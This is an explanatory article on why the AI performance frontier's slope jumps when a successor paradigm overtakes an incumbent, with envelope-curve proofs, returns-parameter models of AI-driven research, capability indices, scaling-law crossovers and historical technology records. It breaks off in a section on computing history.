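# Kinks in the AI performance frontier when a successor paradigm overtakes

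## What are the performance frontier, an AI paradigm and the returns parameter?

The AI performance frontier is the best performance that any AI system has reached by a given date. Researchers chart it by plotting the scores of record-setting models against their release dates, and in the past few years that chart has bent upward. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found a steeper trend after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined a later speed-up at the AI developer Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Such a bend can occur because a new method that started out weaker has overtaken the old one, and the record now follows the new method's steeper curve. It can also occur because AI has begun to speed up its own development by doing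 a growing share of the research behind the next model. The two can look the same on a chart, but they can lead to different futures. A speed-up from a new method needs no feedback from AI into research and can fade as the method matures, while one driven by AI research could keep accelerating if a quantity called the returns parameter is high enough.

### Curves, envelopes and crossovers

A paradigm is a family of methods that share a core design and improve along one curve. Pretrained language models, which learn to predict text, form one paradigm. Reasoning models, which developers train further to work through intermediate steps before answering, form another. The boundary takes some judgement because developers build reasoning models on top of pretrained ones, but it is workable. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses it in one candidate description of the record, which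 fits an independent straight line to each group.

Progress within a paradigm tends to follow an S-curve. It is slow while people learn the basics, then fast, then slow again as performance nears a ceiling set by the core design. The incumbent is the paradigm that holds the frontier now, the successor is the one that later overtakes it, and the crossover is the date when that happens.

In photography, film held the frontier of picture quality for most of a century. Steven Sasson's 1975 digital prototype at Kodak recorded only about 10,000 pixels, far less detail than a frame of film holds. But digital sensors improved faster, and in the 2000s they passed film for most everyday uses. A chart of only the best available picture quality would have shown no sign of digital photography for about 25 years, and then faster improvement.

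In symbols, if P₁(t) and P₂(t) are the performance of two paradigms at date t, the frontier is

F(t) = max{P₁(t), P₂(t)}

The performance frontier is the envelope of the two curves, the line that follows whichever is higher at each date. At a crossover both curves have the same height, so the frontier has no gap, but its slope changes abruptly from that of P₁ to that of P₂. This abrupt change is a kink, and the slope after it divided by the slope before it is the slope ratio. The slope always rises at a clean crossover, because a curve must be climbing faster than the one above it to overtake it. In a level jump, the frontier's height itself changes abruptly, as it would if a developer kept a successor private until it was far ahead and then released it.

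This picture is older than modern AI. The physicist and economist Robert Ayres used envelope curves in his 1969 book *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning*. They appealed to forecasters because one could extend the envelope without knowing which invention would come next. In his 1986 book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*, the McKinsey consultant Richard Foster used S-curves to explain to managers why leading firms lose their markets to newcomers with a different technology. Ray Kurzweil's 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* joined the S-curves into one long exponential, with computing passing from electromechanical machines through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits.

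Foster plotted his curves against effort, whereas most AI charts plot progress against time. A curve plotted against time can steepen merely because more researchers started working on the same paradigm. Kurzweil combined the two explanations of a bend. In his account, each paradigm supplies the tools for building the next, so the succession of S-curves is itself a feedback loop. Separating the two explanations requires a model that explicitly includes research effort.

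### The law of motion and the returns parameter

The standard model comes from the economics of growth. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 for the production of ideas in general, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. In the notation used here it reads

g = δ · E^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, the performance that a fixed amount of computing power yields. If A doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to get the same result. The growth rate of A, g, is the yearly change in A as a fraction of A. E is research input, the labour and experiments that go into improving software.

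The exponent λ describes crowding. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's efforts, so if λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the research input raises the growth rate by only about 41%. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find once the easy ones are gone. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate from the same research input by about 29%. Research productivity, δ, sets how much progress a given research input produces at a given level of efficiency. Most uses of the law treat δ as a constant.

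This literature uses "software" broadly. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, includes everything except additional computing power: algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the programs built around a model, and techniques that make a model think longer before it answers. Reasoning training therefore raises A, although the law has no term for paradigms. Forethought lists this omission among the limits of its model, which assumes smooth trends and leaves out radical paradigm shifts.

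Now suppose that research input grows at a steady rate g_E while δ stays fixed. Taking logarithms of the law and differentiating with respect to time gives

(dg/dt) / g = λ·g_E − β·g

When g is small the right-hand side is positive and progress speeds up. When g is large it is negative and progress slows. In between lies the one rate at which g holds still:

g = (λ/β) · g_E

The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. Under steady growth, cumulative research eventually grows at the same rate as research input, g_E, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If research input doubled every two years and efficiency doubled every year, r would be 2. The simplest way to estimate r from history is to divide the growth rate of efficiency, g, by g_E. A kink could distort this estimate, because a jump in g without a matching jump in g_E raises the ratio.

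As long as people do the research, a high r does not make progress run away. Hold the number of researchers constant and g declines toward zero for any positive β, whatever r may be. The picture changes once AI supplies the research labour, because E then rises with A. Epoch AI writes this as E = cA, where c is the stock of computing power, held fixed. Putting that into the law gives

g = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

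The growth rate now depends on efficiency through a single exponent, λ − β. Every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate if λ exceeds β, meaning r is above 1, and lowers it if r is below 1. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle".

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. The infinite series of doublings then takes a finite total time, roughly 15 times the length of the first. If the first doubling takes three months, which is Forethought's assumption for the recent pace of software, the equation would reach infinity in under four years. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

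No real technology reaches infinity, so Forethought adds a ceiling. Returns shrink with each doubling until they hit zero at the limit of what software can do. An r above 1 today therefore means progress would accelerate for a while, and how long depends on how far away the ceiling is.

The condition also rests on the strong assumption that E = cA. Research takes experiments as well as thinking, and experiments use computing power. Epoch AI warns that the simple model overstates the case for runaway progress if software gains do not greatly reduce the computing power those experiments need. Forethought accounts for this by splitting research input into labour, with weight α, and computing for experiments, with weight 1 − α. At fixed compute only the labour part grows with A, and the condition for acceleration becomes λα/β > 1. If labour had a weight of one half, λ/β would have to exceed 2.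 Forethought reports this reduced ratio as its r, which keeps the threshold at 1 but means that two published values of r may not be the same quantity. Its formula also assumes that extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments to a fair degree, and the loop is even weaker if it cannot.

Steady growth in computing power can keep software progress from dying away when r is below 1. In the simple model, if c grows at a steady rate, g settles at r/(1 − r) times that rate. With r at 0.8, software would improve four times as fast as computing power grows. A developer could therefore see a large and lasting speed-up from automation even with r below 1, as long as computing power kept growing.

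### Measuring the frontier

Researchers observe F(t) but cannot observe A directly, and scores rise with computing power as well as software. Forethought provisionally assumes that each has recently supplied half of the progress. Three measures of F matter most for the accelerations of 2024 and 2025–26.

The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) is informative only for a while, since early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale, borrowing from the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula. A model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope s, has an expected score of

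1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the table of scores, without using release dates or computing power. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them. The same gain in points raises scores more on some tests than on others. Going from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, although the two benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty. When the index was launched, about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Each update refits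 the whole index, so a model's score can change after it is published.

To estimate frontier trends, Epoch AI fits lines only to models that were the best of their group on the day of release. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, so Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6 in July, did not move the frontier. The frontier rises in steps, and any slope given for it comes from a line fitted to those steps. The line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, so one point corresponds to about 26 days.

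AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the index. A third-party summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says it applies the same statistics to a mix of internal and external benchmarks. Because the two indices use different benchmarks, their scales differ, and AECI points can't be converted to ECI points at a fixed rate. It is safer to compare slopes on the same scale. METR does this in its headline figure, a rise 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). AECI also covers well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and progress on these may not carry over to less clearly specified work.

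*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's own measure, the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success against task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. If the horizon doubles, the agent has even odds on tasks that take people twice as long. This does not mean that it works for twice as long, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success is not 50% on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports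 that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third, and varies on the rest.

Each doubling of task length does not add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model line that improved at an even pace would therefore seem to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down.

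A genuine kink is less sensitive to the choice of scale than a smooth bend. Redrawing a frontier on a different scale, such as logarithmic instead of linear, can turn a straight line into a curve, but it cannot smooth out a corner. It also leaves the slope ratio right at the corner unchanged, because it multiplies both slopes by the same factor. Published slope ratios can change with the scale, because they compare average slopes over months or years on either side of the corner.

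The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole record stayed at about 196. The change in measurement made the recent trend steeper relative to the past. Within one suite, trends are more robust than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, whereas a large systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

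The suite had also become too easy, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. The frontier for work that a program can grade is thus some way ahead of the frontier for research judgement, and a feedback loop would need both kinds of ability.

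All three measures record only the best model tested so far. METR says its list is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it skips some releases and publishes results for others late. Each omission keeps the measured frontier flat for a while and makes the next jump larger.

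## Why does the frontier's slope jump when a successor overtakes?

The frontier's slope rises at a clean crossover because the successor must be climbing faster than the incumbent to overtake it. For the same reason, a change of paradigm can never slow the frontier down as long as the curves have no gaps.

### The proof

Suppose both curves are smooth and the successor draws level at date t*. Its lead, d(t) = P₂(t) − P₁(t), is negative just before t* and zero at t*. Over a short interval of length h that ends at t*, the lead therefore grows at an average rate of

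[d(t*) − d(t* − h)] / h > 0

As h shrinks toward zero, this average turns into the slope of d at t*. A limit of positive numbers can be zero but not negative, so

P₂′(t*) ≥ P₁′(t*)

where the prime marks a slope. Just before t* the frontier is P₁, so its slope on the left is P₁′(t*). Just after, it is P₂, so its slope on the right is P₂′(t*). The two are equal only if the curves graze each other with exactly matching slopes, which would be a coincidence. Otherwise the frontier has a kink, and the kink points upward.

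The same holds for any number of paradigms. In *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, Milgrom and Segal (2002) worked out when the maximum over a set of options has a well-defined slope on each side. *Phase transitions in spiked matrix estimation* (2018) restates the part of their result used here. Where several curves tie for the lead, the maximum's right-hand slope is the largest slope among the tied curves, and its left-hand slope is the smallest, because the fastest-rising curve leads just after the tie and the slowest-rising one leads just before it. The result requires regularity conditions, which a finite set of smooth curves always meets.

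An older version comes from John Danskin, a US Navy researcher who applied it to military allocation problems in the 1960s. *Semi-differentiability of generalised L∞ envelopes with applications to supremal functionals* (Katzourakis, 2026) illustrates it with a very simple example. The larger of u and −u is the absolute value |u|, whose slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero even though the graphs of u and −u are both straight lines.

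Away from the crossovers, the frontier's slope is the slope of the leading curve, as a three-curve diagram in *The Envelope Theorem* (Zheng, 2019) shows. So if the frontier slows, the cause lies within the leading paradigm. It may be nearing its ceiling, or its developers may be putting in less money, computing power or research. If an overtaken incumbent retakes the lead, the frontier's slope also jumps up at that second crossover.

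The proof assumes that the two curves meet. It does not cover level jumps, after which the slope can be lower than before. An upward bend in the frontier also does not prove that a crossover happened, because the early half of any S-curve, a surge in spending, and AI that speeds up research bend it upward too.

### Two S-curves worked through

Take an incumbent with a ceiling of 10 and a successor with a ceiling of 20:

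P₁(t) = 10 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 4)))

P₂(t) = 20 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − 9)))

The incumbent and the successor each follow a logistic curve, the standard formula for an S-curve. The incumbent reaches half its ceiling in year 4, and the successor in year 9. In year 6 the incumbent scores 7.3 and the successor 3.6, so anyone choosing between them would pick the incumbent.

With x = e^(−0.5t), setting the two curves equal gives 1 + e^(4.5)·x = 2 + 2e²·x, so x = 1/(e^(4.5) − 2e²), or about 1/75.2. The crossover is therefore at t* = 2·ln(75.2) = 8.64, where both curves equal 9.11.

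At height P, a logistic curve with steepness k and ceiling M has slope k·P·(1 − P/M). At the crossover, the incumbent's slope is 0.5 × 9.11 × (1 − 0.911), or 0.41 points a year. The successor is further below its ceiling, so its slope is 0.5 × 9.11 × (1 − 0.455), or 2.48 points a year, about six times the incumbent's.

The successor takes the lead slightly before its own midpoint, which comes in year 9 at a height of 10. Its slope is still rising then, so the frontier keeps accelerating for about four months after the kink. The slope rises only from 2.48 to 2.5 in that time because the successor's ceiling is only twice the incumbent's. A successor with the same steepness and a ceiling of 100 that took the lead at a height of 9 would keep accelerating for more than four and a half years, and its slope would rise from 4.1 to 12.5. A successor that overtakes well before its midpoint can therefore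 produce a kink followed by years of further acceleration, without any feedback from AI into research.

### What sets the size of a kink

For two logistic curves that meet at height F*, the slope ratio is

(k₂/k₁) × (1 − F*/M₂) / (1 − F*/M₁)

The first factor compares how fast the two paradigms develop, and the second compares how much room each has left below its ceiling. In the example the steepnesses are equal, so the whole ratio comes from the second factor. The successor has 54% of its range left, and the incumbent has 9%.

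This makes the ratio very sensitive to timing. If the successor's midpoint came in year 7 instead of year 9, it would take the lead in year 5.8 and the slope ratio would be only 2.2. If the midpoint came in year 12, the ratio would be 27. The successor's slope at the crossover is nearly the same in both cases (2.3 in the first, 2.5 in the second). The ratio differs mainly because the incumbent is still gaining 1.0 point a year at the crossover in the early case, but only 0.09 in the late one.

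A large slope ratio can thus occur when the old paradigm is nearly exhausted, even if the new one is unremarkable. In the main example, the frontier speeds up sixfold at the kink, but its new pace is only twice the old paradigm's pace in its best year. If the frontier was still climbing at close to its historical best rate in the years before the kink, exhaustion cannot explain a large ratio, and the successor must be developing faster.

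### Crossovers along a compute axis

AI researchers often plot performance against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model, instead of against time. The usual measure is loss, a model's error at predicting text, so lower is better. Over wide ranges, loss above an irreducible minimum falls as a power of compute, C:

lossᵢ = aᵢ · C^(−bᵢ)

This is a scaling law. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line with slope −bᵢ. Setting two such laws equal and solving for C gives the crossing point:

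C* = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁))

Suppose the successor's loss is 25% higher at one unit of compute, so that a₂/a₁ = 1.25, and the exponents are 0.05 for the incumbent and 0.07 for the successor. The two curves then cross at C* = 1.25⁵⁰, or about 70,000 units. At 1,000 units the successor's loss is still 9% higher, and a laboratory that tested it at that scale might well drop it.

The kink at C* is mild, because the slope on log axes rises only from 0.05 to 0.07, or by 40%. Neither paradigm is close to a ceiling in this example, so the ratio of the slopes depends only on the exponents. The ratio is the same on a time axis if compute grows by a constant factor each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, compute would take about eight years to grow from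 one unit to 70,000, and loss would fall by 6.8% a year before the crossover and 9.4% a year after it.

Forecasting such a crossing is much harder than explaining it afterwards. The difference between the exponents is in the denominator of a power in the formula, so small errors in it change C* enormously. If the gap were 0.025 instead of 0.02, C* would be about 7,500 units. If it were 0.015, C* would be 2.9 million. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) shows the same problem with real measurements, in estimating how much more compute one type of model needs than another. It makes the comparison within the measured range and does not extend the weaker type's fitted law past the largest training run, because slight noise in the exponent would have changed the answer greatly.

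Two laws with the same exponent never cross. Their lines are parallel, so the better method is better by the same factor at every scale. Introducing such a method lifts the frontier without changing its slope. Most improvements seem to be of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues removed later refinements from a small modern Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Removing four of them together left the scaling exponent almost unchanged. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) also reports no crossing. Throughout the study's range, an updated version of an older design, the LSTM, had lower loss than the Transformer for the same amount of compute.

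The comparison between the original LSTM and the Transformer was different. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several sizes and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gap grows as the loss falls, so the scaling exponents differ. These models were small, with at most 29 million parameters, and the team warns that the exact multiples depend on the LSTM's fitted exponent. The Transformer was ahead at both loss levels, so the experiment shows the gap widening but doesn't show the crossing. Still, the team draws the lesson illustrated by the 1,000-unit example above, that some methods could hurt performance at small scale but help at large scale, and nobody would find out without doing the large run.

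Differing exponents have a further consequence for software efficiency. To match the successor at compute C, the incumbent needs more compute by a factor of

(C/C*)^((b₂ − b₁)/b₁)

With the exponents above, the power is 0.4. The successor has no advantage at the crossover and about a 16-fold advantage at a thousand times C*. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, efficiency measured against the incumbent then rises by about 76% a year, even if nobody invents anything after the crossover. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar effect in their extrapolations, where the efficiency of a series of ever-larger Transformers with one fixed design grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against a plain Transformer.

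### A crossing in the laboratory

Diffusion language models are a real example of a crossing. Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the tokens around them. Earlier studies that trained each model on its text only once found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

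Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, compared autoregressive and diffusion language models when text is scarce and models have to reread it. They trained 100 models of each type on the same network design, with between 25 million and 100 million distinct tokens and up to 800 passes over them. With little compute, the autoregressive models were better. With more training, they stopped improving and began to overfit, learning the quirks of their training text and getting worse on new text. The diffusion models kept improving and overtook them at every amount of data tested. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model was trained for 50 passes and the best diffusion model for 500.

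This case resembles the two S-curves more than the two scaling laws, since the crossing happens because the incumbent reaches a ceiling. The amount of text sets that ceiling, so more text raises it and moves the crossing to higher compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion overtakes grows as a power of the number of distinct tokens. A developer with plenty of fresh text might therefore never reach that crossing.

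*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility of a crossing that doesn't depend on scarcity. It tested a variant that corrupts text by swapping in random tokens instead of hiding them, and found that it scaled slightly better than masking. Since earlier work had found that masked diffusion and autoregressive models scale at comparable rates, the researchers suggest that their variant could eventually outscale autoregressive models. They fitted their scaling laws to models of 25 million to 570 million parameters, so predicting a crossing at the frontier requires the kind of fragile extrapolation described above.

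### Many small kinks look like a smooth curve

Long records of technology often look like clean exponentials, even if every change of paradigm kinks the frontier, because small, frequent kinks are invisible.

The S-curve example can be extended into an endless series, with a new paradigm every five years and each ceiling double the last. The frontier then doubles every five years, an average growth rate of 13.9% a year, but growth falls to 4.5% a year just before each crossover and jumps to 27% just after it. With the same steepness and long-run doubling time, but a new paradigm every year and each ceiling only 15% above the last, growth varies between 11.5% and 16.4%, and the slope ratio at each kink is 1.4. With a new paradigm every month, the ratio is 1.03. No measure of AI capability could detect a kink that small, so the frontier would look like one smooth exponential.

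Whether a change counts as a new paradigm or an ordinary improvement depends partly on the scale at which it is viewed. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, cites work by Theodore Modis that breaks a large S-curve into a cascade of smaller ones, so what looks like one paradigm at a coarse scale can be many at a finer one. Real innovations also differ in size and speed. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* argues that overlapping curves of varied sizes should produce fluctuations around the long-run trend that look almost random, with no regular cycle.

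A kink is visible only if one step is much larger than its neighbours, and the history of language models may contain such steps. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they could explain up to 2023 (on a log scale), while most of the innovations whose benefit did not depend on scale contributed less than a factor of 1.5 each. They conclude that progress has been more punctuated than smooth trend lines suggest. Their data end before reasoning models appeared.

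A smooth past trend is also weak evidence about the next kink, because a successor does not affect the frontier until it takes the lead. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* similarly argues that one technology levelling off does not tell us when the overall trend will end. It gives the example of the airspeed record, where several generations of engine each levelled off and then gave way to the next.

### What blurs a kink

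Even a large crossover may not leave a sharp corner in the data, partly because paradigms mix. Developers can add the new method to the old one gradually. Each hybrid slightly outperforms the last, so there are several small kinks instead of one large one, as in the monthly series above. Reasoning models mix paradigms in a different way. They start from pretrained models, so progress in pretraining raises the successor's curve as well as the incumbent's.

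Slow adoption blurs any measure of the systems people actually use. If a share s of users has switched to the successor, average performance is (1 − s)·P₁ + s·P₂, and its slope is

(1 − s)·P₁′ + s·P₂′ + s′·(P₂ − P₁)

The first two terms together move gradually from the old slope to the new one as s rises. The third comes from the switching, and it can make the average rise faster than either paradigm for a while. Two years after the crossover in the main example, the successor leads by 4.2 points. If half the users have switched by then and another 30% switch each year, the average rises by 2.4 points a year, although the successor gains only 2.1. When the switching ends, the average rises more slowly, and an observer might wrongly conclude that progress in the new paradigm is slowing. The frontier doesn't have this problem because a single adopter is enough to set a record.

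Capability indices blur the kink in a third way, because a successor does not overtake on every task at once. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) compared two models of 1.7 billion parameters, one autoregressive and one diffusion, over about 150 passes through the same data. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one on all the coding benchmarks, but at different stages of training. Part of this difference in timing may come from how each test was run, which the researchers say can shift the crossing point.

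Suppose an index averages ten equally weighted tasks. On each task the slope jumps from 0.4 to 2.5 points a year, and the crossovers are two months apart. The index has no large kink because its slope rises in ten steps of 0.21 points a year, spread over a year and a half. On a chart with a few dozen models, this would look like a gentle upward curve. The total change in slope is the same as for a single task, but averaging obscures the date of the change, which is the easiest way to link the bend to a particular release.

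### The choice of scale

All of these slopes depend on the units of performance, and general capability has no natural units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. This criticism extends to the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose intervals assume that every benchmark's scores follow an S-curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models. The time horizon has real units, minutes of human work, but treating them as units of capability leads to strange results. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719, so by that measure a single version update added more capability than the whole previous history of AI.

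The essay concludes that the gently rising index and the explosive time horizon are essentially the same picture on different vertical axes. If so, whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential has no answer. The slope ratio at a kink, though, is the same on every smooth scale. Let h be any smooth, strictly increasing relabelling of the score, such as a logarithm. By the chain rule, the relabelled frontier h(F(t)) has slope

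h′(F(t*)) · F′(t*)

on each side of the crossover. The frontier has the same height on both sides, so the factor h′(F(t*)) is the same too, and it cancels when one slope is divided by the other.

The factor no longer cancels in slopes averaged over months or years, because the frontier's height changes over that time. The table shows the main example with average slopes in place of the slopes at the kink.

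| Scale | At the kink | Six months on each side | Two years on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the score | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Score as given | 6.1 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Exponential (doubles with each point) | 6.1 | 9.5 | 47 |

With two years of data on each side, the same event is a threefold or a 47-fold acceleration, depending on the scale of the axis. Shorter windows bring the estimates closer together but leave fewer models to fit. A slope ratio for a real acceleration therefore means little without its scale and window, and ratios from different scales shouldn't be compared directly.

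The cancellation also fails if the scale itself has a corner. A steadily improving series of models would then appear to kink at that score, even without a crossover. The y-axis essay suggests that this could happen where a measure joins easier tests to harder ones. In the METR task suite it analyses, roughly the shortest quarter of the tasks are single software steps, and most of the rest are longer projects. A long project requires many steps to go right in a row, so a small gain in reliability per step produces a large gain in completed projects. The longer tasks may therefore separate models more sharply, and steady progress would look faster once models reached them. The essay offers this as a possible cause of the 2024 bend but calls its evidence far from conclusive.

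Plotting each series of models separately should distinguish a corner in the scale from a crossover. A corner sits at a fixed score, so every series should bend there, including late models from the old paradigm that reach that score months after the leaders. In a crossover, the frontier bends because the method changes, so the incumbent's own curve should continue below the new frontier without a bend, if anyone is still building and testing such models.

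## Do past technologies show such kinks?

Some past technologies show such kinks, but real records are rougher than smooth S-curves. Technologies often improve in jumps with long waits between them, and competing technologies can overtake each other several times. Some of the sharpest accelerations came without any obvious change of paradigm.

### Steps instead of smooth curves

In 2005, the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. The paths of rival technologies could cross more than once or not at all. In lighting, arc-discharge lamps improved every few years and overtook gas-discharge lamps, which regained the lead almost 20 years later with a large improvement. A single S-curve described these histories poorly, contrary to the textbook account, in which a new technology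 starts below the old one, rises along an S-curve, crosses the old one once and stays above it.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) extended the data to six markets and turned the step pattern into a forecasting model. For each technology, they recorded the best product on sale each year, judged by the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps or pixels per square inch for monitors. Their "step and wait" model has one equation for the size of the next step and another for the wait before it. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, but the model estimates these for all technologies together, so the estimates for a technology with a short history also draw on data from the others.

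The team fitted the step and wait model to 25 technologies, held back the last five years of each record, and compared its forecasts with those of rival models. Its median error was 0.20 on a logarithmic scale, or roughly a fifth of actual performance. Three types of S-curve had errors between 0.27 and 0.31, and an exponential had 0.45. A forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, lower than that of every smooth curve. When the team added information such as the number of competing technologies, the error of step and wait fell to 0.13, while no other model got below 0.30. Several models then tied with it on a second measure, which divides the error by the level of performance.

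A five-year test favours models that predict flat stretches. In the team's estimates, the median technology goes about four and a half years between steps and then improves by about 68%, so many technologies would barely move in the test period. Some steps also appear because the team measured performance by the best product on sale, which cannot change until somebody launches a better one. But that can't explain incandescent bulbs, which averaged nearly 20 years between improvements of about 12%.

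If technologies move in steps, a successor will often take the lead in a single step, so the frontier jumps to a new level instead of showing a clean kink. The slope at the crossover then means little, and a change of pace shows up only in trends averaged over several steps. With typical waits of four and a half years between steps, that could require a decade of data on each side of the crossover. There may also be more than one crossover date, as when liquid-crystal monitors first passed cathode-ray tubes in 1996, lost the lead for a few years, and regained it for good in 2001.

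The data support the envelope picture in one respect. Technologies introduced later tended to improve faster, and the correlation between growth rates and calendar time was above 0.6. Successors need to improve faster to catch up, but the trend doesn't guarantee that any particular newcomer will. Optical storage arrived 45 years after magnetic storage, yet its estimated growth rate was less than half as high.

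### Records that stopped

A frontier can also stall for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) collects 11 performance records that contain 18 plateaus in total. The plateaus lasted 21 years on average, and the periods of progress lasted 20. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to inform AI forecasts, picked out the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test. It gives their dates and lengths but does not identify what ended each one. For three of the records, the history of the machines and buildings shows what ended the plateaus.

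| Record | Plateau began | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude reached by a person | 1935 | 16 years | Rocket aircraft |
| Altitude reached by a person | 1970 | 53 years as of 2023 | Nothing by 2023 |
| Land speed | 1909 | 12 years | A more powerful petrol car |
| Land speed | 1939 | 24 years | Jet cars |
| Land speed | 1970 | 27 years | A more powerful jet car |
| Height of structures | 1963 | 46 years | The Burj Khalifa skyscraper |

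Only two of the six plateaus clearly ended with a new technology. The Burj Khalifa, which overtook radio masts held up by cables, is a borderline case because its structural design was fairly new but tall buildings and tall masts had coexisted for decades. The other two completed plateaus ended when someone built a better version of a familiar machine.

Jet cars come closest to the textbook picture. The first one reached only 331 mph in 1962, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars*, while the land speed record, set by a piston-engined car in 1947, was 394 mph. In 1963 Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 mph, which beat the old record by just 3%, so there was hardly any jump in level. Jet drivers then added nearly 200 mph in about two years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the rate of improvement at 1.8 mph a year before the first jet vehicles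 and 164 mph a year after.

Much of the speed of that rise came from earlier work in aviation. Breedlove paid $500 for an engine of a type designed for fighter aircraft, so the jet engine had already been through the costly early part of its S-curve. In data on cars alone, the technology would have seemed to appear from nowhere and mature almost at once.

A lack of money and people may have held the old technologies back, as well as any ceiling in their design. AI Impacts notes that several of its plateaus include the Second World War, which redirected research. Both the altitude plateau that began in 1935 and the land-speed plateau that began in 1939 cover the war years.

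A successor can also stall soon after rapid early gains. Lasers raised the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then did not change for 19 years. As space rockets replaced rocket aircraft, the altitude record rose from about 24 km in 1951 to the distance of the Moon in 1968, then stopped rising two years later.

### The long record of computing

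Computing, Kurzweil's example, is the standard case of a smooth trend that spans many technologies. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from manual arithmetic and mechanical calculators to personal computers. He linked performance tests, starting with the time needed to add numbers, and estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of a fixed amount of computing power.

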